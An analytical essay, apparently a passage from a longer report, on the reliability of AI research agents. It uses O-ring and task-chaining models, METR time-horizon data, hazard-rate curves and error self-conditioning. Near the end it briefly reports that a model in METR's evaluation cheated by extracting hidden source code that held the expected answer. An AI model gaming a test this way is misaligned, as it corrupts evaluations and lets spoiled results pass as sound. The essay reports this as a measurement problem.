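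About half of what firms produce goes into making other products. In a simple version of Jones's model, doubling productivity therefore eventually raises output eightfold. If firms used none of their output this way, output would rise by a factor of 2.8. In both cases, part of the increase comes from extra investment in capital. If capital stays fixed, using products to make other products squares the gain, so doubling productivity raises output fourfold.

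If half of all research output became input to later projects, the 51% gain from raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% would grow to about 128%, because those projects would have more sound results to build on. The one-half figure comes from the wider economy, and the right figure for research could be much higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out what happens when a later project builds on a wrong result.

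### When people believe wrong results

So far, a spoiled project has been worth nothing, but a wrong result that people act on, such as a mistaken finding that a system is safe, is worth less than that. Let L be the average loss from a spoiled project, taking into account the chance that people believe it. The net value of an average project is then:

pV − (1 − p)L

If a sound project does good worth V and a spoiled one does harm worth L, a project's expected value is negative whenever its probability of being sound, p, is below L/(V + L). If a spoiled project does as much harm as a sound one does good, p has to be above one half. With ten equally reliable steps, each step must then be at least about 93.3% reliable, and with 100 steps, about 99.3%.

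If L equals V in the ten-step example and a sound project is worth 1, the average project has a net value of −0.30 at 90% reliability per step, 0.20 at 95%, and 0.81 at 99%. An agent with 90% reliable steps still produces 35 sound results in every 100 projects, but the batch as a whole does more harm than good, and doubling the number of projects would double the net harm.

The harm also makes reliability more valuable once projects are worth running. Going from 95% to 99% per step raises the number of sound results by 51% but roughly quadruples net value. At 95% per step, a 1% improvement in every step raises net value by 63%, compared with 10% if there were no harm. These percentages are large partly because benefits and harms nearly cancel at the starting point, so the absolute gain is more informative. Each additional sound project in a batch of fixed size is worth V + L, since it adds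 a good result and removes a bad one.

Much depends on the size of L, which is hard to estimate. If a spoiled project did ten times as much harm as a sound one did good, the average project would be worth −0.05 even at 99% reliability per step. If the harm were only a tenth of the good, projects would be worth running above about 79% per step. The harm is probably near the low end of this range for a mistaken claim about a minor training trick, but it could be far above the high end for a mistaken claim that a powerful system is under control.

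L also depends on how often readers believe spoiled projects. Suppose a believed error does as much harm as a sound result does good, but readers believe only a third of the spoiled projects. L is then one third of V, and projects at 90% per step have a net value of 0.13 instead of a negative one. This assumes that readers still believe all the sound projects. If they became suspicious of everything agents produced, good results would lose value too, and the laboratory might gain little from readers' caution.

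Charles Jones makes the related point that, in the economy as a whole, weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. He is referring to deliberate misuse, such as an attack on the financial system or a virology laboratory, but unintentional mistakes can have a similar effect in research. For example, one wrong result about how to measure a model's honesty could ruin every later project that uses the same measurement, even if every other step in those projects is correct. L would then grow with the number of projects that relied on the result, and a single average figure for L would be too simple.

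### Is a product only a sum in logarithms?

Anyone who takes the logarithm of the O-ring formula will find that the multiplication disappears:

log p = log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ

Each step now contributes separately, so improving one does not change what another adds. One might conclude that the complementarity between steps is only a matter of units, and that the steps do not really reinforce each other.

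The algebra is correct and useful for planning. For a success rate of 80%, the negative logarithms of the ten reliabilities must sum to at most 0.223. A designer can treat this as an error budget and divide it among the steps. An equal division allows each step to fail about 2.2% of the time, and a difficult step can have a larger share if the others get smaller ones.

But a laboratory cares about how many sound results it gets in total, and the sum of the logarithms doesn't measure that. In the earlier example of careful and careless workers, pairing by skill produced 1.06 units and mixing produced 0.90. Customers would therefore receive 18% more goods from workers paired by skill, even though the logarithms of the two pairs' outputs add up to about −1.6 either way.

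A logarithmic scale also hides how uneven the results are. Kremer notes that if skill has a symmetric distribution, output in his model is skewed towards high values, but its logarithm is symmetric. For instance, three agents with evenly spaced per-step reliabilities of 91%, 95% and 99% produce about 39, 60 and 90 sound results per 100 ten-step projects. The gap between the top two agents is about 30 results, compared with about 21 between the bottom two.

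A laboratory might still value its results on a logarithmic scale, because a second success is worth less to it than the first. This would not change the argument for a single project that ends up either sound or spoiled. If p is the probability that the project is sound, its expected value is p times the worth of a sound result plus (1 − p) times the worth of a spoiled one. That value rises linearly with p, however much the laboratory cares about success.

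Diminishing value matters more across many projects, or when each error removes only part of a project's worth. If a laboratory needed just one sound answer to a question and had already run 20 attempts, a higher p would add little, but because of the laboratory's needs and not the algebra. Logarithms also cannot account for the harm done by wrong results. The logarithms for ten steps at 90% add up to −1.05 whether or not anyone believes the spoiled projects, and a negative net value has no logarithm.

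## Chains in which people do some of the steps

In the calculations so far, an agent does all ten steps of a project. If people do some of the steps or check the agent's work, a laboratory may run out of researchers' time long before it runs out of computing power. It then needs to know how many sound results it gets for each hour of that time.

Two economic models from early 2026 deal with work divided between people and machines, though neither is specifically about research. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) ask how often a person should stop an AI to check its work. Gans and Goldfarb ask what happens to the remaining human work when machines take over part of a job.

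### Checking only the last step

Demirer and colleagues treat production as a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI and check the output. In an AI chain, the AI does several consecutive steps, passing each output straight to the next step, and a person checks only the last output.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist might ask an AI for the report, letting it fetch the data and run the analysis too, and would then read the report without seeing those two earlier steps.

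Suppose a person needs time t to request and check a result, and the AI gets each step i right with an independent probability qᵢ. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the whole chain again. The average number of attempts is one divided by the chance that all the steps succeed, so the expected human time per accepted result is:

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

This puts Kremer's product in the denominator. A chain of ten steps takes 1.67t of human time if each step is 95% reliable, and 1.11t if each is 99% reliable. Each hour of human checking therefore produces 51% more results at 99% than at 95%, which matches the earlier gain per project.

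A laboratory can also divide the ten steps into shorter AI chains, with a check at the end of each. The table shows the total human time for one project, in multiples of t, if every check takes the same amount of time.

| Checks per project | q = 80% | q = 90% | q = 95% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one chain of ten steps) | 9.31 | 2.87 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 2 (chains of five steps) | 6.10 | 3.39 | 2.58 | 2.10 |
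| 5 (chains of two steps) | 7.81 | 6.17 | 5.54 | 5.10 |
| 10 (every step) | 12.50 | 11.11 | 10.53 | 10.10 |

When each step's reliability, q, is 95%, checking only at the end requires the least checking on average, counting repeats. At 80%, adding a check halfway reduces the total because the AI has less work to repeat after a mistake. The two arrangements require the same amount of checking when 1/q¹⁰ equals 2/q⁵, at a q of about 0.87. Below about 0.78, adding a third check reduces the total further.

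Liang's rule for inspections keeps each stretch of work above a target reliability, but the model of Demirer and colleagues has no target. In their model, an AI chain can fail most of the time as long as a person can reject the failures with little effort. At the switching point of 0.87, only one in four attempts at the full ten steps succeeds.

The switching point moves if some outputs take longer to check than others. Reading a finished paper probably takes longer than looking over a table of measurements. If the final check took 3t and the halfway check took t, the halfway check would be worthwhile at any reliability below about 94%.

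The formula also leaves out the cost of running the AI. At 95% reliability, an agent runs an average of 16.7 steps per accepted result with one check at the end, and 12.9 with another check halfway. If the computing for an average step costs more than about a quarter of what a check costs, two checks are cheaper than one even at 95% reliability. Projects with long training runs could easily exceed that threshold.

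### Why the AI may get a step that a person does better

Demirer and colleagues show that AI chains can be an exception to economists' usual expectation that each task goes to whoever has a comparative advantage in it. A chain needs one check however many steps it contains, but giving a middle step to a person splits the chain in two and adds another check.

Suppose an AI is 95% reliable at the first and last of three steps but only 70% reliable at the middle one, which a person can do perfectly in 1.2t. If the middle step were the only one, the person should do it, since checking the AI's work would take 1.43t on average. But in the full chain, the three steps take 3.31t of human time if a person does the middle one and 1.58t if the AI does all three. The AI should keep the middle step as long as it is right more than about a third of the time.

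Wages can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, an expert needs five hours for a step and costs five units an hour, or 25 units in total. An AI succeeds at the step only one time in eight, but someone who costs one unit an hour can check each attempt in an hour. Using the AI takes eight hours of human time on average instead of five, but saves the firm 17 units.

The order of the steps also affects how much human time a job needs. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person five hours to do or one hour to check. The AI never fails at five of them and fails 90% of the time at the others. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job needs at least 30 hours of human time. If the easy steps all come first, it needs only 26, because one check covers all five.

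In the ten-step research project, preparing the data, writing the code, running it and measuring performance are consecutive steps. If agents are best at this engineering work, as some earlier evidence suggests, research may be well suited to long AI chains. But researchers often go back and change the design after seeing the first results, and each return to a step that needs human judgement would break the chain.

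### Small gains and sudden changes

As an AI improves, the way of organising the work that takes the least human time can change abruptly. In the ten-step example, a laboratory would drop the halfway check when reliability passed 87%. Both arrangements take 4t of human time at that point, so human time would not jump, but it would start to fall faster. A 1% rise in q saves about 5% of the human time below the switching point and about 10% above it.

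The change is larger if it also affects who does the work. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps. An expert paid 5 an hour spends one hour on the first step and another handing over the work. A less skilled worker paid 2 an hour spends four hours on the second step, bringing the total cost to 18.

The AI is much worse at the expert's step. If α is its chance of succeeding at a step of standard difficulty, it succeeds at the second step with probability α and at the first with probability α⁶. The cheapest arrangement then depends on α:

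| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | People do both steps | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | The expert does step 1, and the AI does step 2 with a check | 10 + 2/α |
| Above 0.77 | The AI does both steps, and the less skilled worker checks the result | 2/α⁷ |

As α rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the cost falls only from 18 to about 12.6. By 0.9, it is 4.2, and the process no longer uses the expert. The paper suggests that this is one reason firms invest heavily in AI even when the returns seem small at first.

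When the firm stops using the expert, the AI still fails in about 84% of attempts. The arrangement pays only because a less skilled worker can recognise the failures. That assumption may be realistic for a form whose figures have to add up, but it is a strong one for research, where someone who could not have designed an experiment may also be unable to see that its design is wrong.

The paper also connects these chains to the constant-elasticity rule that economists use for whole economies. Inside each firm, no amount of one step can replace another. Yet if firms' ability to use the same AI varies in the right way, the economy can behave as if human and AI-assisted work were partial substitutes. This is another reason not to apply economy-wide estimates of substitution to a single research project.

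### Three tests on data about jobs

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on 872 American occupations, using a government database that divides them into about 18,000 tasks. They combined the database with human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and with Anthropic's data on what people had used its Claude models for. The database does not put tasks in order, so they used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to arrange each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence.

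They first checked whether the tasks that people did with AI came in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, and the average occupation had 2.10 runs. They then shuffled the task order 1,000 times and separately reassigned the AI labels at random 1,000 times. The real runs were longer and fewer than those in nearly all the shuffled versions.

Next, they tested whether people use AI less when the tasks it suits are scattered. For example, sales engineers, history teachers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks in the database, and AI could speed up 32% of them. People used AI for a larger share of tasks where the suitable ones were closer together.

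The researchers measured this across all occupations by counting each run of suitable tasks as one task and dividing the new total by the original number. An occupation with five tasks, two of them suitable and adjacent, scores 4/5, or 0.8. With a broad definition of suitable tasks, a score 0.1 higher was associated with a share of AI-assisted tasks 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. With a stricter definition, they found no clear effect.

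A final analysis compared similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 tasks from 1,748 types of activity. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points after controls for the family of occupations or the type of activity. With those controls, AI use in tasks two places away made almost no difference.

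These results fit the model, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other, or people may not want to keep switching between tools. The comparison of similar tasks only partly addresses the first possibility, and the researchers do not claim a causal effect. The order of tasks is also uncertain, since different prompts to the language model gave overlapping but not identical sequences.

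For AI research, the biggest gap in the data is how much people check the AI's work. Most of the tests count a task as done by AI whether or not a person worked on it too. Among tasks that people had mostly delegated to Claude, the effects of neighbouring tasks were smaller and often not statistically significant. The tests therefore provide some evidence that AI use clusters, but much less that people leave whole runs of steps to AI without checking them. They also do not measure q, so they cannot show whether reliabilities multiply.

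### When the final check misses an error

The formula t/∏qᵢ assumes that people notice every mistake, as does Sobel's model of counting banknotes. Here, people must notice mistakes from the last output alone. The model's savings come from keeping the earlier steps "beneath the awareness of the human worker". Silent errors, such as fabricated steps and data leakage, break the assumption that people will notice every mistake.

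Suppose the final check catches only half of the spoiled results and never rejects a sound one. With ten steps at 95% reliability, each accepted result takes 1.25t of human time instead of 1.67t, but a quarter of the accepted results are spoiled. At 80% reliability, the time falls from 9.31t to 1.81t, but about 81% of the accepted results are spoiled.

When checking gets worse, the human time per sound result is still 1.67t at 95% and 9.31t at 80%, but spoiled results are now mixed in with the sound ones. A laboratory that measured only the hours its people spent per accepted result would therefore think it had become more productive.

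More careful checks would help, but they take longer because a person has to read the code and trace each number back to its source. If the time for a proper check grew in proportion to the number of steps, one check of a ten-step chain would take 10t. At 95% reliability, the project would then need 16.7t, compared with 10.5t for checking every step separately. Under that assumption, chaining never saves human time. For most research, checking time probably grows with the number of steps but less than proportionally, since a person can examine the riskiest steps and skip others.

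The cases that reach people may also be harder than average. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating reviews inside organisations, warns that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how many human hours the remaining ones take. If an agent takes over nine cases in ten, but the tenth used to take half of the human hours, the organisation saves half of those hours, not 90%. The same could happen in research if agents finish the straightforward experiments and leave people with the results that nobody can explain.

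### Where the saved time goes

Demirer and colleagues treat human time as something to reduce. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker's total time is fixed, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

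Suppose machines do the first k of n steps with fixed qualities a₁ to aₖ, and a person spends hᵢ hours on each of the others. If q(h) is the quality of a step that gets h hours of human attention, then output is proportional to:

a₁ × … × aₖ × q(hₖ₊₁) × … × q(hₙ)

The hours must add up to the person's fixed total. How much a machine helps depends on its own quality and on how quickly q rises with time.

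Suppose a researcher has ten hours for a project with ten steps. The researcher gets a step right 80% of the time when spending one hour on it, and doubling the time halves the error rate. With one hour for each step, about 11% of projects are sound. If machines with 99% reliability do five of the steps and the researcher still spends one hour on each of the other five, 31% of projects are sound. If the researcher instead uses all ten hours, spending two on each remaining step, 56% are sound.

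In this example, a machine can be worth using even if it is less reliable than the person it replaces. The researcher is 80% reliable at every step, but handing one step to a machine would raise the project's success rate as long as the machine was more than about 64% reliable. This is because the researcher can spend the freed hour on the other nine steps, which raises the reliability of each from 80% to 82%, and these gains multiply across the nine steps.

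Automating one step also changes the value of automating the next. With 99% reliable machines, automating the first step adds about 6 percentage points to the success rate and automating the fifth adds about 12, because the first four are already more reliable. Suppose automating a step costs as much as 8 points of success are worth. Automating one step would lose money, but automating five would add 45 points at a cost equivalent to 40. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's finding that firms may need to adopt automation in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly.

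The steps that people keep also become more valuable. One extra percentage point of quality at a single human step would add 0.13 points to the success rate before any automation, and 0.62 points after machines have taken over five steps. Gans and Goldfarb find that, when automation is partial, workers' income can rise for this reason. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

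He also discusses a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In the ten-step example, this division of work would be best if machines were 95% reliable. A researcher who spent all ten hours on the last step would get it right 98% of the time, and 62% of projects would be sound, compared with 60% if machines did everything. If machines were 99% reliable, the researcher would no longer improve the result.

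### Will researchers spend the time where it helps?

The focus mechanism works only if people put their extra hours into the steps that need them. Gans (2026) points out in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that an hourly contract can set a minimum time for each task but cannot stop workers from spending more time on the tasks they like. A researcher might use the extra hours to improve a favourite piece of software instead of checking the data. If all five extra hours in the example went into one of the five human steps, 38% of projects would be sound instead of 56%.

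A laboratory might also prefer to give the researcher a second project. With one hour for each human step, two projects would produce an average of 0.62 sound results, compared with 0.56 from one project done more carefully. But they would produce 1.38 spoiled projects instead of 0.44. If spoiled projects were harmless, the second project would be worthwhile. If a spoiled project did as much harm as a sound one did good, the two hurried projects would do more harm than good, while the single careful project would still do more good than harm.

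Spending more time on the human steps cannot repair errors in the mach
steps, either. If machines do five steps at 95% reliability, at most about 77% of projects can be sound, however long the researcher thinks about the conclusion. The researcher could spend some of that time checking the machines' work, but the formula treats the quality of that work as fixed.

People may also get worse at the steps they keep. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, studies jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group may have little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. For example, a researcher who has cleaned a dataset by hand may know which strange values come from a faulty sensor. If an agent does the cleaning, the researcher has more time to interpret the results but may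 no longer know which values to look for.

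## Whether errors at different steps are independent

The 60% success rate for ten steps at 95% reliability assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If no project contained more than one error, the ten 5% error rates would add up, and only 50% of projects would be sound. If errors always occurred together, they would all fall on the same 5% of projects, and 95% would be sound.

The value of extra reliability also depends on whether errors at different steps are independent. In a ten-step project, raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step increases the number of sound projects by 51% if errors are independent, but by only 4% if they always occur together. The O-ring model's steep gains from reliability therefore require errors to be spread across projects.

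No published study seems to measure how errors at different steps of AI research occur together. The closest evidence is on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which proposed this measure, found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

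The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple formula fits these data quite well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute of the task. (The minutes are those a person would need, not the agent's own.) The success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

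success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the task's length and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which serves as its half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

A chain of independent, equally risky steps produces exactly this curve, with a half-life of 13.5 steps if each step is 95% reliable and 69 steps if each is 99% reliable. The steps can differ in length, because the formula gives the same result for one 60-minute task as for six consecutive 10-minute tasks.

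With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. These ratios predict an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. Ord calculated that, at METR's original rate of progress, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

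Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. These are close to the first four premises of the argument about research. But he presented the constant rate as a rough pattern and a reasonable starting assumption, and he noticed that people did not follow it. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but theirs was above 20%.

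### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with the length of the task:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

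Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its best fit.

The table shows what different values of k imply for an agent or a person with a 50% horizon of five hours.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
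| Success on 20-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

A lower k means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The last row implies that people who can do half of all five-hour tasks are reliable only on tasks of up to a fifth of a second, which is surely too short. A curve can fit well for tasks of middling length and still be badly wrong for very short or very long ones.

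A falling hazard rate also means that reliability on short tasks is a poor guide to reliability on longer ones. If k is 0.6, an agent with a five-hour horizon completes 84% of half-hour tasks. Someone who treated a five-hour project as ten such tasks and multiplied the probabilities would expect a success rate of 18%, but the curve gives 50%.

The amount of improvement needed also changes. Halving the hazard rate at every point is only guaranteed to double every time horizon if the rate is constant, but a version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the Forethought website claims that it does so whatever the shape of the curve. If k is 0.6, halving the hazard rate would roughly triple every horizon, and reducing it by a third would double them.

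### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR uses a log-logistic curve rather than a Weibull curve. The log-logistic curve is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale, and it fits the data slightly better. The two curves are similar for success rates near 50%, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he thinks it matters more that nobody knows which curve is right. This gap in knowledge is serious for a ten-step research project, because each step must be about 99% reliable for the project to succeed 90% of the time if errors are independent.

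Testing more agents on the same tasks would not help much. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, an agent that was 99% reliable would fail only about three of the 300. The tasks would also have to be almost free of flaws. If flaws made 2% of them impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

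### Easy and hard projects

METR's data record whether agents succeed on tasks of different lengths, but not when during a task they go wrong. A value of k below 1 therefore does not show that agents become more careful or learn from their mistakes as they work.

Ord explained in a footnote to his first paper that if some tasks are harder than others per minute of work, the hazard rate for the whole set falls with length even if it is constant within every task. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the attempts still going after many steps are mostly on easy tasks.

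Suppose an agent makes no errors in the half of its projects that are of a familiar kind, and is 90% reliable at each step of the others. Its average reliability is 95% per step. After ten steps, all of the familiar projects and 35% of the others are free of errors, or 67% of the total, compared with 60% if every step in every project were 95% reliable. The chance of an error falls from 5% at the first step to 2.8% at the tenth among projects with no errors so far, even though the agent has not improved.

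With 100 steps, half of the projects would be sound, whereas multiplying the average reliabilities predicts 0.6%. The prediction is too low because the average of several tenth powers is never lower than the tenth power of the average, and the same holds for hundredth powers. When something such as a well-documented dataset or an unfamiliar field makes all the steps of a project easier or harder, multiplying the average reliabilities gives too pessimistic a result.

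Assuming independence also exaggerates the benefit of better agents. Suppose per-step reliability on the hard projects rises from 90% to 98%, raising the overall average from 95% to 99%. The share of sound ten-step projects then rises from 67% to 91%, an increase of 35%, compared with 51% under independence. With 100 steps, the increase is only 13%, whereas under independence the number of sound projects would be about 62 times as large. Identifying the easy projects in advance might be worth more to a laboratory than a better agent.

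METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides direct evidence of such a mixture. An agent based on GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

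OpenAI's figures on its own research staff show a similar pattern. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the agents would complete only about 21% of the longer tasks. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard rate would have put the second at about 5%.

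Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers decide what to delegate, so these are not random samples, and they may delegate long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved.

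Differences in difficulty can also make an agent look worse than the simple formula suggests. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis that gives each task its own difficulty, estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random. The second estimate is lower because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it.

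In replies, people who work with METR dispute the size of this gap, saying that METR's own method already comes close to the random-task definition. One of them, a statistician, built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the re-analysis treats errors in estimates of human working time as differences in difficulty, since many of the longest tasks have no human timings.

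A mixture can make the simple formula too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on which measurement the formula starts from. If a laboratory starts from the average reliability of a single step, it will underestimate how many long projects succeed. If it starts from a 50% horizon, it will overestimate success on shorter projects, because some of them are too hard for the agent regardless of length.

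The slow decline in accuracy along the chains in *Openhagen Worlds* may also come from a mixture of easy and hard cases, or from leaving out the runs that did not reach the end.

### A slower decline outside software

Success falls even more slowly with task length in a much broader set of tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models written tasks from across the American economy and asked people with experience of the work to grade the answers. The July 2026 version has more than 60,000 evaluations of over 6,000 tasks. The graders judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits.

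A task ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get a usable answer. If the hazard rate were constant, a 60% chance of success would fall to 0.6% over the same increase in length. In an earlier version, with more than 17,000 evaluations, Mertens and colleagues found a drop of about 7.6 points.

The researchers measure the decline as the change in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in task length. This was −0.27 in their data and −1.08 in METR's. For computing and mathematics, the occupations closest to AI research, it was −0.29. They doubt that errors in the reported task lengths explain the difference from METR, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the type of work more likely explains it, since METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers.

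This study is weak evidence about chains of research steps. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. Even for a week-long task, the model wrote one short answer rather than carrying out a week's worth of dependent steps. The graders also saw only the final answer, so they could have missed silent errors.

Success rates can decline slowly as tasks get longer and still be low. During the study, which ended in late 2025, the best models never reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes. If length has little effect on success, making tasks shorter does little to prevent failure, so a laboratory could divide a project into very small pieces and the agent could still get many of them wrong.

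### Errors that breed further errors

Mistakes can also be connected within a single project, because an agent reads its own earlier work before it does the next step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

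Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy then declined. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

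Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had become long. Larger models mostly overcame this problem but not self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current research agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them, although the models were tested on adding numbers, which is much simpler than research.

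Self-conditioning seems to contradict the O-ring formula, because it makes errors depend on each other. But if the first error already spoils a project, it does not matter how many more follow. The chance of a sound project is exactly:

P(step 1 is right) × P(step 2 is right, given that step 1 was) × … × P(step n is right, given that all earlier steps were)

This product is valid even if errors at different steps are dependent, as long as each step's reliability is estimated from projects with no errors so far. Self-conditioning affects only projects that already contain an error, so it doesn't change the product.

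If an agent becomes less reliable after its first mistake, estimates based on its average accuracy per step will understate its chance of completing a project without errors. Suppose an agent is 95% reliable at each step until it makes a mistake, and 70% reliable from then on. Over ten steps, 60% of its projects are free of errors. But its accuracy averaged over all steps is about 90%, which would predict that only 35% are. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong, so multiplying their average accuracies would cause the same problem.

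Measuring reliability on isolated steps can cause the opposite mistake. An agent that nearly always gets the first step right may do worse later, when it must keep track of a long record. Multiplying its first-step score across the chain would then overestimate its chance of completing the chain without error, as it would have for Qwen3-32B.

Errors that make later errors more likely matter more when each one does limited damage, as in Kremer's wider definition of q. Suppose every error removes 10% of a project's remaining value. If all steps are 95% reliable, a ten-step project loses about 5% of its value on average. If reliability drops to 70% after the first error, the average loss rises to about 9%. Early errors also matter more if someone could still correct them, because a quick correction would also prevent the later errors they cause.

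### How far current agents get

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a reply to the re-analysis of its data, a METR researcher gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably the same model. This is much shorter than the 93 minutes that a constant hazard rate would predict from the 50% figure, and close to the 44 minutes that a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would predict.

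METR takes both horizons from one curve with two parameters, so the match is not independent confirmation. Better results on very long tasks can change the slope of that curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent does no worse on short tasks. In March, METR also corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its figures.

METR has since added stronger models. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A research agent that did something similar could report a good result for a spoiled project.

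METR published new results in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

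All these horizons depend on the kind of work. METR's January note reports that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that in real research at OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. A laboratory therefore cannot safely use METR's figures to estimate per-step reliability in its own projects. It would have to record where its own agents first go wrong, separately for easy and hard projects.

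## Whether one bad step spoils a research project

We can know where an agent first goes wrong without knowing how much the mistake harms the project. The O-ring calculation assumes that a project needs all of its steps and that an error at any step destroys most of the project's value. These assumptions are about research in general, so the mistakes of human scientists are also evidence about them.

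### Four kinds of fault

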